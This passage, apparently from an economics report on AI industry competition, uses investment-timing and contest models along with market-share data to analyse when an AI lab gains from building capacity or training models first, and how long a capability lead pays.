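| A monopolist that chooses its own date | 0.333 | 0.435 |
| The first of two plants built by a cartel | 0.200 | 0.262 |
| Both firms in the race, in total | 0.488 | 0.616 |
| Both plants of the cartel, in total | 0.400 | 0.469 |

The second row is the natural benchmark for deterrence. It holds the date fixed and shows what the first mover would build if it took the follower's plans as given and the follower then made its best reply. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on strategic investment call a similar benchmark "open loop" and define it as what a firm would build if its rival never saw the investment. Relative to the second row, the first mover overinvests by 0.050, or a little over a quarter.

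The next two rows show why the first mover still builds less than a monopolist. At the lower volatility, investing early cuts the monopolist's capacity from 0.333 to 0.259. The prospect of sharing the market cuts it further, to 0.182, and deterrence adds back 0.050. Investing early therefore reduces the first mover's capacity by more than deterrence increases it.

The cartel in the table owns both firms and can build one plant for each. With β = 2, Huisman and Kort's formulas for a monopolist that can invest twice give a plant of size 0.2 at X = 0.20 and another of the same size at X = 0.40. The racing firms build both plants sooner and larger than this cartel does. Comparing the race with the cartel therefore suggests that racing leads to overinvestment, but comparing it with the monopolist with one plant could suggest the opposite. Neither comparison counts what customers gain from lower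 prices.

The open-loop benchmark applies to labs that keep their contracts secret, because capacity that a rival can't see doesn't deter the rival. These labs have no reason to build the extra 0.050. If a lab is building to deter, we should expect it to publicise the size of its clusters and, above all, the terms that stop it from backing out. Labs do announce large totals, but they disclose much less about these terms.

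### When the first mover already has a business

The largest AI labs already sell a great deal of computing by answering customers' requests, so they are not entering an empty market. Huberts, Dawid and colleagues (2019), in *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment*, gave one of the two firms in Huisman and Kort's model some capacity at the start. This incumbent can expand once, and the other firm can enter once.

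In their main example, which uses different units from the one above, the incumbent starts with 2.37 units. If no rival could enter, it would wait until demand reached about 289 and add 1.25 units. With a rival waiting to enter, it expands when demand is only 167 and adds just 0.33. The entrant then waits until demand reaches 208 and builds 1.73.

The incumbent has little incentive to expand, since new capacity lowers the price of everything it already sells. It expands when demand reaches 167 because the entrant would otherwise enter at that level, and a small expansion is enough to postpone a large entry. Huberts and colleagues conclude that the incumbent deters entry through the timing of its expansion rather than its size.

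The result depends on the incumbent being able to make a small investment. When Huberts and colleagues fixed the investment at the same size for both firms, the entrant went first, because the incumbent could no longer protect its business cheaply and the entrant had no existing sales to damage. It therefore matters whether an AI lab can add capacity in small amounts. A lab can rent a few thousand chips from a cloud provider, but a gigawatt campus with its own power supply is much harder to buy in part.

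Moving first in this model also doesn't determine which firm is larger in the long run. The incumbent stays ahead if it starts with more than about 0.62 units of capacity, a quarter of what it has in the main example; otherwise the entrant overtakes it. A lab's lead in total capacity may therefore reflect what it had before the race more than who moved first in the latest round.

### When both firms can keep building

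In these models, each firm invests only once, or expands only once if it is the incumbent. Labs can order more capacity whenever they like, so the follower can respond by building more.

Spence's 1979 work allowed firms to build capacity over time, but in a market where demand never grew and capital never wore out. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, describes firms in such a market as racing to a point where all investment stops, after which a firm that got there with more capacity keeps its advantage for good. If a 1 per cent fall in price raises the quantity customers buy by 2 per cent, Novy-Marx's formula for this static market implies that a firm that builds first ends up with 58 per cent of capacity and its follower with 42 per cent.

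The first mover's advantage disappears if demand grows or capital depreciates at all. There is then always another unit to build, and the smaller firm has more incentive to build it, because a lower price reduces its revenue on fewer units. If neither firm worried about preemption, the firm with 42 per cent would invest once the price was about 27 per cent above the competitive level, while the firm with 58 per cent would wait until it was about 41 per cent above. The larger firm could try to invest first, but the smaller firm can anticipate this and invest slightly sooner, at the lowest possible cost. Novy-Marx shows that the smaller firm can always make the larger firm's attempt unprofitable.

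In these equilibria, the larger firm adds nothing until the smaller one has caught up, and then they grow together. The smaller firm catches up sooner when demand grows quickly and capital wears out fast. A first mover that expects this has no reason to build extra capacity at the start. Durable capital, which let the first mover commit itself in Spence's model, lets the follower commit itself here.

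*Strategic Irreversible Investment* reaches a similar result by a different route. With the numbers above, the simple rule described earlier is to build whenever the price reaches 0.16, which leaves new capacity only just paying for itself. The monopolist invested at the same price but made a large profit, because its price could keep rising afterwards. When two firms respond to every rise by building more, the price never goes above 0.16.

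Firms can keep some profit if the price at which they next invest depends on the size of the larger firm. Suppose both invest when the price exceeds 0.16 + 0.04/K, where K is the larger firm's capacity. They wait for a price of 0.20 if the larger firm has 1 unit, but only 0.18 if it jumps ahead to 2. A firm that overbuilds therefore brings forward its rival's next investment as well as its own, and lowers the prices that both will get in future. In this equilibrium, too, the smaller firm does all the building until the two are the same size.

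Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2008), in *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*, studied firms that add and remove capacity in large steps. They found that preemption races and excess capacity in the short run often go together with coordination on capacity in the long run. So a burst of building by two labs is a poor guide to how much capacity either will have in the long run.

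Being able to build in small steps can help a first mover if its rival cannot do the same. *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost* (Ruble, 2019) models one firm that can spread its investment over time and another that must invest all at once. The first firm adds just enough at each moment to make entry unattractive, then completes its project in one go. Ruble notes that Google built up computing capacity in the late 1990s by linking ordinary personal computers, while buying a high-end system from a supplier would have meant a much larger single purchase.

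*The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016) gives an example of how small the early step can be. Capital costs 0.5 a unit today and will later cost either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. A firm that must buy everything at once prefers to wait. A firm that can buy in two stages orders 0.05 units now, the amount it would want even if the price rose to 0.9. If the price falls, it brings its total to six times that amount. Anthropic's strategy of securing data centres first and most of its chips later has the same structure.

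A follower can respond in any of these ways only if it can see what the first mover has built and can build more itself. AI labs may be unable to do either. Novy-Marx describes another equilibrium in which two firms share a monopoly's profits because each instantly matches any expansion by the other, and shows that even tiny errors in what they observe would destroy it. The strategy in which the smaller firm catches up is more robust to such errors, but a lab still can't catch up if it can't get chips or power. An early order is most likely to give a lab a lasting lead in capacity when suppliers are close to sold out. If a rival can buy the same chips a few months later, the first mover needs some other benefit to justify ordering early. Novy-Marx accepts that there can be one when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because the first mover then gains customers whom a rival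 couldn't win back with extra capacity alone.

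## When does the first mover use more of its capacity for training?

The models so far leave out how a firm uses its capacity. A lab has to divide its chips between training and serving customers, and the amount of capacity it uses for training can move in a different direction from the share. If the first mover and the follower each use 25 units for training, but the first mover has 80 units in total and the follower has 100, their training shares are 31 per cent and 25 per cent. A first mover that built little because it built early could therefore appear to be putting a high priority on training.

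### A lab with no rival

A lab with no rival should assign chips to training until one more chip would earn as much by serving customers as by improving the model. A chip that serves customers earns money now, while a chip used for training improves a model that earns money until the lab replaces it. Suppose a chip can earn $10,000 in a year by answering requests. If using it for training that year would raise revenue by $6,000 in each of the next two years, the lab should train more (ignoring interest). Each additional chip improves the model less, and the lab should stop adding chips when the gain falls to $5,000 a year.

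Having more capacity does not by itself lead a lab to use a larger share of it for training. Suppose that, at any scale, 1 per cent more training capacity raises revenue by 0.3 per cent and 1 per cent more serving capacity raises it by 0.6 per cent. The lab then does best to use 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or a third, of its capacity for training, however much it has. The best share would rise to a half if 1 per cent more serving capacity raised revenue by only 0.3 per cent, as it might if the customers not yet served would pay much less.

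*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI affects economic growth, applies the same principle to a whole economy. A planner who wants to maximise the value of consumption over time divides computing between training and inference. Training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference determines how many copies of the AI can work on them. The planner can also replace some training with inference by letting a model compute for longer on each task. Performance in the model depends on

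C·ι^(1/m),

where C is the computing that went into the largest training run, ι is how many times more computing the model uses per task, and m is between 1 and 2. If m = 2, a model that uses 100 times as much computing per task performs like one from a training run ten times as large. There are limits to this. Most techniques can make up for at most a ten- to hundredfold difference in training, so the hardest tasks still need a large run.

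Whether extra training or extra inference is cheaper depends on how much customers use the model. Suppose a lab has spent $1 billion on training and wants the performance of a run ten times as large. With m = 2, it can spend another $9 billion on training or, if every request needs the improvement, another 99 times its current inference bill. Training is cheaper if that current bill is above about $91 million, so a lab that expects heavy use has more reason to train. A profit-seeking lab would not choose the same training share as GATE's planner, though, because the planner has no rivals and also counts benefits that customers keep.

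Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a single lab that wants to maximise its profit. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The lab chooses the number of parameters n, which are the model's internal numbers, the amount of training text d and the amount of text t that it sells. It measures both amounts of text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Its profit is

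[ω·f(q) − δt]·t − (6nd + 2nt)/E.

The part in square brackets is the price of a token, which rises with the model's quality q and falls as the lab sells more. The function f translates quality into what customers will pay, ω and δ describe demand, and E is the number of computing operations that a dollar buys. Training takes 6nd operations and inference takes 2nt, so the training share is 3d/(3d + t). The lab uses half its computing for training if it sells three times as many tokens as it trains on, and a tenth if it sells 27 times as many. These figures leave out research experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024.

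A lab can find its best training budget by comparing a slightly larger model with its current one. Suppose it spends $4 billion on training and $8 billion on serving, and earns $20 billion. A model with 1 per cent more parameters, trained on 1 per cent more text, costs about 2 per cent more to train and 1 per cent more to run. That adds $160 million, or 0.8 per cent of revenue. Under the scaling laws that Hao and Merrill use, quality rises by about 0.3 per cent. The larger model is worth training only if customers will pay at least 0.8 per cent more for that improvement.

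Hao and Merrill compared their results with the actual growth in training, which has been about fivefold a year. They consider it a reasonable default that what customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality. In that case, the model's upper limit on growth is about 4.1-fold a year, so labs' training is growing too fast to maximise profit. The comparison has two flaws that nearly cancel out. The fivefold figure counts computing operations while the limit is in dollars, and spending in dollars would have grown only about 3.6-fold. But the limit is also far above the model's exact optimum. With or without these flaws, the actual growth is profitable only if what customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality (roughly with quality to the power 0.8).

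This doesn't show that a race explains the rest. The model holds the number of potential customers fixed, but a growing market would justify more training even for a lab with no rival. But when a lab runs out of training data, cheaper chips can reduce its training budget instead of encouraging a larger run. Hao and Merrill leave competition between labs to future work.

### Training as a contest

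A rival gives a lab another reason to train, since a better model can win customers from the other lab. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits from a new market. One spends x on training and the other spends y, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Neither gets its money back, so the first lab expects to gain

xV/(x + y) − x.

If its rival spends y, a lab does best to spend √(yV) − y. If both labs choose at the same time, each spends V/4, has an even chance of winning and expects to gain V/4.

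Now suppose one lab commits first to spending x, and the other sees this before choosing how much to spend. The follower spends √(xV) − x, which brings total spending to √(xV). The first mover therefore expects to gain √(xV) − x, which is greatest when x = V/4. The follower then spends V/4 too, so moving first does not by itself change how much either lab spends.

This differs from the earlier capacity example, in which the first mover built 30 units instead of 20 because its rival would then build less. In the contest, the follower's best reply is largest when the first mover spends V/4. A slightly larger or smaller training budget barely changes the follower's spending, so the first mover has no reason to move away from V/4.

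*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) showed that moving first matters when the players are unequal. The favourite, which is more likely to win when both choose at once, commits more if it moves first, while an underdog that moves first commits less. For example, the prize might be worth 1.5 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog, perhaps because the favourite has more existing customers who would pay for a better model.

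| Who commits first | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's expected gain | Underdog's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.24 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Favourite | 0.56 | 0.19 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Underdog | 0.33 | 0.17 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The favourite gains from spending more because the underdog then spends less, as its chance of winning no longer justifies the cost. The underdog can't discourage the favourite this way, because the favourite responds to higher spending by spending more itself to protect its lead. If the underdog instead spends less, the favourite can too, and both save money.

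People behave partly as this theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), favourites who moved first spent more than they would have in a simultaneous contest, and underdogs often chose the best reply. Total spending was also higher than in the simultaneous equilibrium.

But if the labs can choose who goes first, both prefer the underdog to do so. The underdog's expected gain is 0.17 if it leads, 0.16 if both labs choose at once and 0.06 if it follows. The favourite's is 0.67 if it follows, which is more than it gets by leading or by choosing at the same time. So the underdog does better by committing early whatever the favourite does, and the favourite then does better by waiting. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) recounts that Baik and Shogren (1992) and Leininger (1993)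 independently found this order of moves.

The first mover in this equilibrium spends about half as much on training as the follower, and less than it would if both chose at once. Total spending falls from 0.60 to 0.50. So if two labs of unequal strength freely choose who moves first, and nothing else depends on that order, we should expect the first mover to train less.

### Why AI labs might not behave this way

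Besides influencing its rival, an AI lab that trains early may sign up customers before they have another choice, or use the model to speed up its next research project. Suppose early training is 20 per cent more effective than later training, and the prize is worth 1 to each of two equal labs. A lab that commits alone at the start then spends 0.30 and its follower spends 0.24. The first mover expects to gain 0.30 and the follower 0.16, so each lab wants to be first.

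In the unequal example, the favourite still prefers to let the underdog go first if early training is less than 20 per cent more effective. Above that level, the favourite prefers to commit early too. Both labs then move at the start and spend 0.36 and 0.24, as in the simultaneous contest. A race to train early may therefore lead both labs to train at the same time, rather than produce a first mover that trains more.

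With more than two labs, moving first can matter even if the labs are equal. If three labs compete for a prize of 1, each spends 0.22 when all choose at once. If one commits before the others, it spends 0.38 and the others spend 0.19 each. The first mover can discourage its rivals because each follower is an underdog against the other two labs combined. Dixit found more generally that with many players, if none has a better than even chance of winning, each has a reason to commit to spending more than it would if all chose at once. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason to expect a leading AI lab to train more, because several labs are competing and it is hard to identify one with a better than even chance of beating all the others.

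The underdog's promise to train little may also be hard to believe. In the unequal example, it spends 0.17 and expects the favourite to reply with 0.33. Once the favourite has done so, the underdog would prefer to have spent 0.24, and an AI lab could then train more. Training early can commit a lab to a large amount, because it can't take back computing it has already used, but not to a small amount.

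The size of the prize may depend on how much the labs train. More training might shrink it if labs divert chips from profitable services or train such similar models that prices fall. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi studied contests in which more spending makes the prize smaller, and found that the favourite may lead or both players may commit at once. In one of their examples, each player divides a fixed resource between producing a shared prize and fighting over it. Each most prefers to follow, but would rather lead than have both choose at once, so either player moving first is an equilibrium.

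Even so, whenever one player leads voluntarily in their model, it spends less than it would in the simultaneous contest. If training instead increases the prize, by making AI useful to more customers, both labs may train more without either gaining from moving first. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize that starts at 1 and grows by 0.2 for every unit that either spends. This works like a 20 per cent discount on training. Each lab spends 0.31, compared with 0.25 if the prize stayed at 1, whether they choose together or one after the other.

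All of these effects of moving first also require the follower to know what the first mover has done. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) shows that if the follower knows how much the prize is worth to the first mover but must pay a fee to see the first mover's spending, the advantage of committing disappears completely, however small the fee. The follower can work out what the first mover will spend, so it has no reason to pay. A first mover that expects not to be watched can't influence the follower, so it chooses the same amount as in the simultaneous contest.

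The first mover keeps its advantage even if the follower must pay a small fee to look, provided the follower sees the results of the spending rather than the amount spent. Results depend partly on luck, so the follower can't work them out in advance and has a reason to look. AI labs keep their training budgets private but release finished models to the public, so a strong model could discourage a rival even if a large training budget did not.

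However, a lab's results may arrive too late to affect its rival's training. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that rivals can see a lab's new capabilities only after a delay, when the lab puts them to use. In the sample from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Anthropic released eight frontier versions, a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. A lab can choose a release date in a week, but it must have planned most of the training long before. For a single generation of models, the simultaneous contest may therefore describe the labs better than any contest with a first mover.

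### Lost revenue, default and leaks

Training costs a lab more if it could have sold the same computing to customers. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 1, and a unit of training costs one lab 1 and the other 1.5, because the second lab's customers would have paid more for time on its chips. If the labs choose at the same time, the one with the lower cost does 0.24 units of training and the other does 0.16. The higher cost has the same effect on training as a smaller prize, so it makes that lab the underdog.

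According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic runs its computing as one pool, and demand has historically exceeded capacity. Training therefore reduces its sales. But the company describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and gives priority to frontier research. It may accept the lost sales because it expects research to bring larger sales later.

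A lab that has already paid for more chips than its customers need loses little revenue by training on them. A first mover can easily be in this position, because it orders capacity before demand has grown enough to fill it. Its training share may then start high and fall as customers arrive. This would happen even without a rival, so a high training share in a newly opened cluster is weak evidence that the lab is trying to deter a rival. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes a falling share for the industry as a whole, with 40 per cent of AI computing going to training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years.

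Debt can make a lab train more if its lenders bear part of the loss when it fails. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize of 1, and each borrows the money for training and repays it only if it wins. If they choose their spending simultaneously, each spends 0.33, compared with 0.25 if they used their own money. But if one commits first, it spends 0.28 and the follower spends 0.32. The first mover holds back because the follower, which owes nothing if it loses, would respond to higher spending by spending more itself.

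This extra incentive disappears if lenders can see how much each lab trains and charge enough interest to break even. If they can't, or if labs expect a rescue, the incentive may be large. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) finds that, across a wide range of assumptions in its model, firms invest as much as they can in training their AI, and most don't recover the money. *The AI investment race*, which models a similar winner-take-most competition, finds that debt also puts firms at risk of being forced to sell specialised assets if the boom ends.

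The risk of default can also reduce training, because a lab needs revenue to pay its bills. Suppose a lab has 100 units of capacity, each of which could earn 1 from customers this year, and owes its cloud suppliers 70. Unless investors cover a shortfall, it can use at most 30 units for training. If it had committed to pay 80, it could use only 20. A first mover that signs large take-or-pay contracts may thus have less freedom to train than a more cautious rival. This problem is worse for independent labs, since Google or Meta can pay for training with profits from other businesses.

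Leaks of know-how reduce a lab's reward for training because they help its rival too. Suppose a quarter of the benefit of each lab's training spills over to the other. Two equal labs competing for a prize of 1 would then each spend 0.15, instead of the 0.25 they would spend without leaks. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) describes a related effect on capacity in robotics. When firms pool what they learn from using their robots, each firm's investment also makes its rival more productive, which pushes competing firms towards investing too little relative to the paper's baseline.

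The order of moves matters more if know-how leaks only from the first mover to the follower. With the same leak of a quarter, the first mover spends 0.25 and the follower spends only 0.19, because it gets the rest from the first mover's work. The first mover trains more than the follower, but no more than it would without the leak. Its expected gain is 0.25, as before, while the follower's rises to 0.31. Each lab would then rather be second, which weakens the race to be first. The saving from copying could be far larger. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes that a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion and a "good-enough" model $40 million.

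### Putting date, capacity and training together

No published model appears to have two labs each choose when to invest, how much capacity to build and what share of it to use for training. In Huisman and Kort's model, firms choose when to invest and how much capacity to build, but that capacity has only one use. Dahl and Stokkereit let each firm choose when to invest and which of two projects to pursue, but neither project represents training. In *Power Couple?* (2026), two AI developers choose the capability of their models and then their prices, while the amount of renewable energy capacity is given. The firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* divide their resources between speed and safety, not between training and inference.

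The claim that a first mover invests earlier, builds more and trains more combines separate results whose assumptions are not necessarily compatible. Preemption models require a commitment that rivals can see. Capacity contracts partly meet this condition, but training budgets are harder to see and easier to change. A more realistic joint model would probably have the labs choose their dates and capacities first, then choose their training levels roughly simultaneously.

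In such a model, the first mover could still train more because it has built more capacity, even if its rival never sees its training budget. A lab with more chips has already served the customers who pay most, so it gives up less revenue when it moves another chip to training. The first mover could therefore be the lower-cost lab in the earlier example, which trained 0.24 units while its rival trained 0.16. But if it also had 50 per cent more capacity than its rival, both labs would use the same share of their capacity for training.

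## How long does a lead in AI pay?

The first mover in the earlier timing example had the market to itself for more than seven years, but a lab's flagship AI model faces a new rival of similar or greater capability more than once every two weeks, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Going first can still be profitable if customers are slow to leave, or if an early lead helps a lab build its next model.

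### How quickly a model loses its share of the market

The paper follows weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major lab. Its data cover 358 model versions from 41 AI developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version's internal numbers no longer change, so the quality of its answers doesn't decline with age. Customers who leave do so mostly because something better has come along.

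To compare versions, the paper starts from the scores that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gives models on a common set of tests. It then estimates a single capability score for each version with an item-response model, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each version at the same time. Examiners use the same method to compare pupils who sat different exams. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scores zero. One unit is the standard deviation across paid versions, and the capability of the best model on the market rises by about one unit a year.

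The paper's main results cover 62 frontier model versions, those in the top tenth for capability when they launched. Customers need a few weeks to adopt a new model, so the paper compares each version's share of revenue with its share in week four. The median frontier version had lost half of that share after another twelve weeks, three quarters after twenty weeks and 96 per cent after a year.

Newer versions from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share. The lab's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely a lab's models substitute for one another, and price changes explain almost none of the loss. To get this split, the paper assumes that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices keep the same appeal, and it attributes any fall in their combined share to better alternatives. If it uses only versions at least a year old, the part attributed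 to rivals drops to 53 per cent. The speed of the decline doesn't depend on this assumption.

A version's revenue can hold nearly steady while its market share falls, if the market grows fast enough. A version with 10 per cent of a market worth $100 million a year earns $10 million. If its share then falls to 0.8 per cent while the market grows to $1.2 billion, it still earns $9.6 million. Something close to this happened on OpenRouter, where paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8 per cent less than in week four. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest labs. If the market had grown only as fast as those labs' revenue, the median version would have earned 67 to 78 per cent less.

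OpenRouter's customers also switch models more readily than most. They can do so by editing one piece of text in their software, and many use several models at once. Large companies that have tested a model in their own systems and negotiated a contract will switch more slowly, but the data leave them out. The data also exclude the labs' own chatbots, where a lab usually moves all users to its new version on the day of release, so the old version loses its users at once but the lab keeps them.

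How fast a version loses share depends on what customers use it for. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, while the paper found no decline in translation. One extra unit of capability multiplies a version's share, relative to the alternatives outside the paper's sample, by about 20 in programming and by less than 2 in trivia. A lead is therefore worth most to a lab in programming, where the lab can also lose it fastest.

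### What a short lead is worth

By the paper's estimates, all the revenue a frontier version earns after its launch period is worth about five months of revenue at its week-four rate if the market stops growing, and about 14 months if the market grows as fast as OpenRouter did. With more moderate growth and a gross margin of 60 per cent, a version that cost $1 billion to develop must reach a revenue rate of roughly $3 billion a year within a month of launch to recover that cost.

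The same estimates give a rough value for a lead. Suppose three labs are level, each with 27 per cent of the market, and open models have the rest. If one lab pulls ahead by 0.3 units, or about three and a half months of progress, its share rises to 46 per cent once customers have adjusted, and if it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 per cent. In a market worth $100 billion a year (an invented figure), a lab that held a 0.3-unit lead for three and a half months would earn about $5.5 billion more than if it had stayed level.

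That would pay for a large training run, but it is small beside OpenAI's $250 billion contract with Microsoft. A lab that signs such a contract must expect to fill the capacity with paying customers or to lead many times over. (The paper also finds that labs invest too little by the standard of what is best for society, because customers keep much of the gain.)

A lab can lead repeatedly because it carries over much of its work from one version to the next, including data, methods, software and partly trained models. The paper estimates how long this advantage lasts from 47 occasions when a release lifted a lab by at least 0.15 units relative to the average of the five leading labs. The typical lead was 0.51 units in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Based on trends fitted to all the months, the lead shrinks by about 40 to 50 per cent a year, with a wide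 margin of error. This is much slower than the decline of a single version, because the lab can keep improving while the version does not change. The extra revenue from such a release showed no measurable decline within a year, though this estimate is also imprecise.

Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged from a third to two thirds. Its individual model versions declined like everyone else's, but it stayed ahead by releasing new ones. The paper's formula implies that a lab with 27 per cent of the market would lose about 87 per cent of its share within a year if it stopped releasing new versions. A lab therefore has a strong reason to secure computing for its next model, whether or not an early order would discourage a rival.

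### Why a lab might prefer to follow

A lab that waits can use better chips and better algorithms. On OpenRouter, the price of inference at a given capability and speed fell by 71 per cent a year. A lab that needs chips is less certain to save money by waiting, since chip rental prices rose in early 2026.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that increases its training spending every year with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from progress in chips and algorithms. Suppose that each year this progress quadruples the effective compute a dollar buys, and the frontier developer also triples its spending. Suppose too that a model's error cannot fall below a certain floor, and that 90 times the effective compute halves the error above it, roughly as one well-known scaling law implies. If the two developers start level, the gap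 between their models' errors widens for about three and a half years, to 21 per cent of the starting error above the floor. It then shrinks as both models approach the floor, and after ten years it is about 10 per cent.

However, customers may not care about error in this sense. A programmer who wants accurate help with tasks of a few hours will eventually find the cheaper model good enough, but one who wants to delegate the longest possible task may always prefer the frontier model. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, but that it closes on a measure without one only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute. Even where the cheaper developer catches up, the gap first widens for three and a half years, which is a long time when a version loses half its market share in twelve weeks.

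A follower can also learn from the leader through distillation, which means putting many questions to the leader's model and training its own model on the answers. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, would cost $500,000. The leader may have spent far more learning how to produce them. The follower still has to pay for its own training, and it can't start until it has access to the leader's model. The leader can block suspicious customers or keep the model to itself, but either would reduce its sales.

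Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even cheaper to follow the leader. A cloud company can sell access to one without paying for its development, so competition keeps the price near the cost of running it. If every lab that keeps its weights private stopped improving, the formula in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* implies that each would still lose about 41 per cent of its share in a year to open models. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the best open model and the frontier narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 units. Another improvement of that size would raise the yearly loss to about 66 per cent.

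If following is cheap enough, firms can end up competing to enter second rather than first. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two firms that could enter a new market. The first to enter gets all the profit until the second enters, and then they split it equally. The second pays at most half as much to enter because it can learn from the first.

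Suppose entry costs the first firm 100 and the second 40, with the discount rate, growth and lower volatility from the earlier capacity example. A firm that could keep the market to itself would enter when total profit reached 16 a year. But the second firm would enter at 12.8, so it would follow the first immediately. The first firm would therefore get only half the profit, so it waits until the total reaches 32.

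Even then, each firm would rather wait, because it saves 60 if the other goes first. Entering would gain it 6 a year, after subtracting 10 of interest on the entry cost from 16 of profit. A firm is indifferent between entering and waiting if its rival enters at a rate of 6/60, or 10 per cent a year. If both firms enter at that rate and profits stay at 32, the first entry takes five years on average. The delay is expensive for the firms. When total profit is 16, a single firm with the market to itself would be worth 100 after paying for entry, but the two waiting firms are together worth only 50.

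An AI lab that follows could well save more than half the cost of developing a model. It would save much less on capacity, since it still needs chips to serve customers and a rival's earlier order doesn't make them cheaper. It also wouldn't get an equal share of the market straight away. In the $100 billion example, falling three and a half months behind cuts a lab's revenue by $13 billion a year, far more than the $1.5 billion assumed earlier for a frontier training run. Following therefore makes more sense for a developer that sells cheap models than for a lab that depends on having one of the best.

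### What would make a lead grow

An early lead might instead help the leader get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this for two economic blocs in a future where AI can do any job a person can. The model applies to labs only by analogy, but it makes clear what a lead requires to grow.

Let x be the leader's advantage in technology and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both in logarithms. Once any initial head start is over, and if hardware isn't scarce,

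yearly change in x = −ax + bz

yearly change in z = cx − dz.

Here a and d are the rates at which the two gaps shrink by themselves, for instance through imitation. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and c how much better technology increases use. If a and d are positive, the lead widens when

bc > ad.

For example, if each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year on its own, bc has to exceed 0.04. That happens if a 10 per cent lead in use adds more than 2 percentage points a year to the lead in technology, and a 10 per cent lead in technology adds more than 2 percentage points a year to the lead in use.

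When hardware is scarce, use can't grow faster than the supply of chips, and the leader's income becomes important. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. Let k be the rate at which a lead in hardware shrinks by itself, and m how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of hardware. If other investment adjusts quickly, the lead can widen when

bm > a(k − m).

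If a and k are 0.2 and m is 0.1, b must exceed 0.2. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader that can afford to buy chips.

The most powerful mechanism is the use of AI in AI research, which can make a negative, so that a lead in technology grows without any help from wider use. Sytsma's upper estimate assumes that better software currently doubles what a given amount of computing can do every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research makes this progress four times as fast. Half of the progress counts towards the broader technology gap, and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. The technology gap then grows by

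0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 a year,

which means that it doubles about every 17 months. But this assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower does so at about the same time, or quickly copies the results, the effect on the gap could be close to zero.

Sytsma simulated the model with head starts of 3 to 24 months and randomly chosen values for the other parameters. The lead shrank in only about a fifth of cases. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent of simulations, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. In 96 per cent of these cases, a was negative. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the lead widened.

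These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so the conditions for a widening lead are more useful than the percentages. The range for a makes it negative in about five draws out of eight, and b and c can each be anything from 0 to 1 because no historical evidence narrows them down.

Labs probably meet those conditions less easily than blocs would. They sell their models to the public, hire one another's staff and buy similar chips, so know-how should spread between them faster. If the technology gap shrank at 0.6 a year instead of 0.2, bc would have to exceed 0.12 instead of 0.04. Income also matters less, because a lab with lower profits can raise money from investors or suppliers.

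### Which case fits late 2026?

The leading labs' best models have similar capabilities. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind, the closest Gemini had been to the top since February.

Other developers have been catching up too. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent and its advantage over the fiftieth by 66 per cent. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points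 more. However, voters may not notice differences that matter in long programming tasks, so the votes may understate how much the models differ for the customers who pay most.

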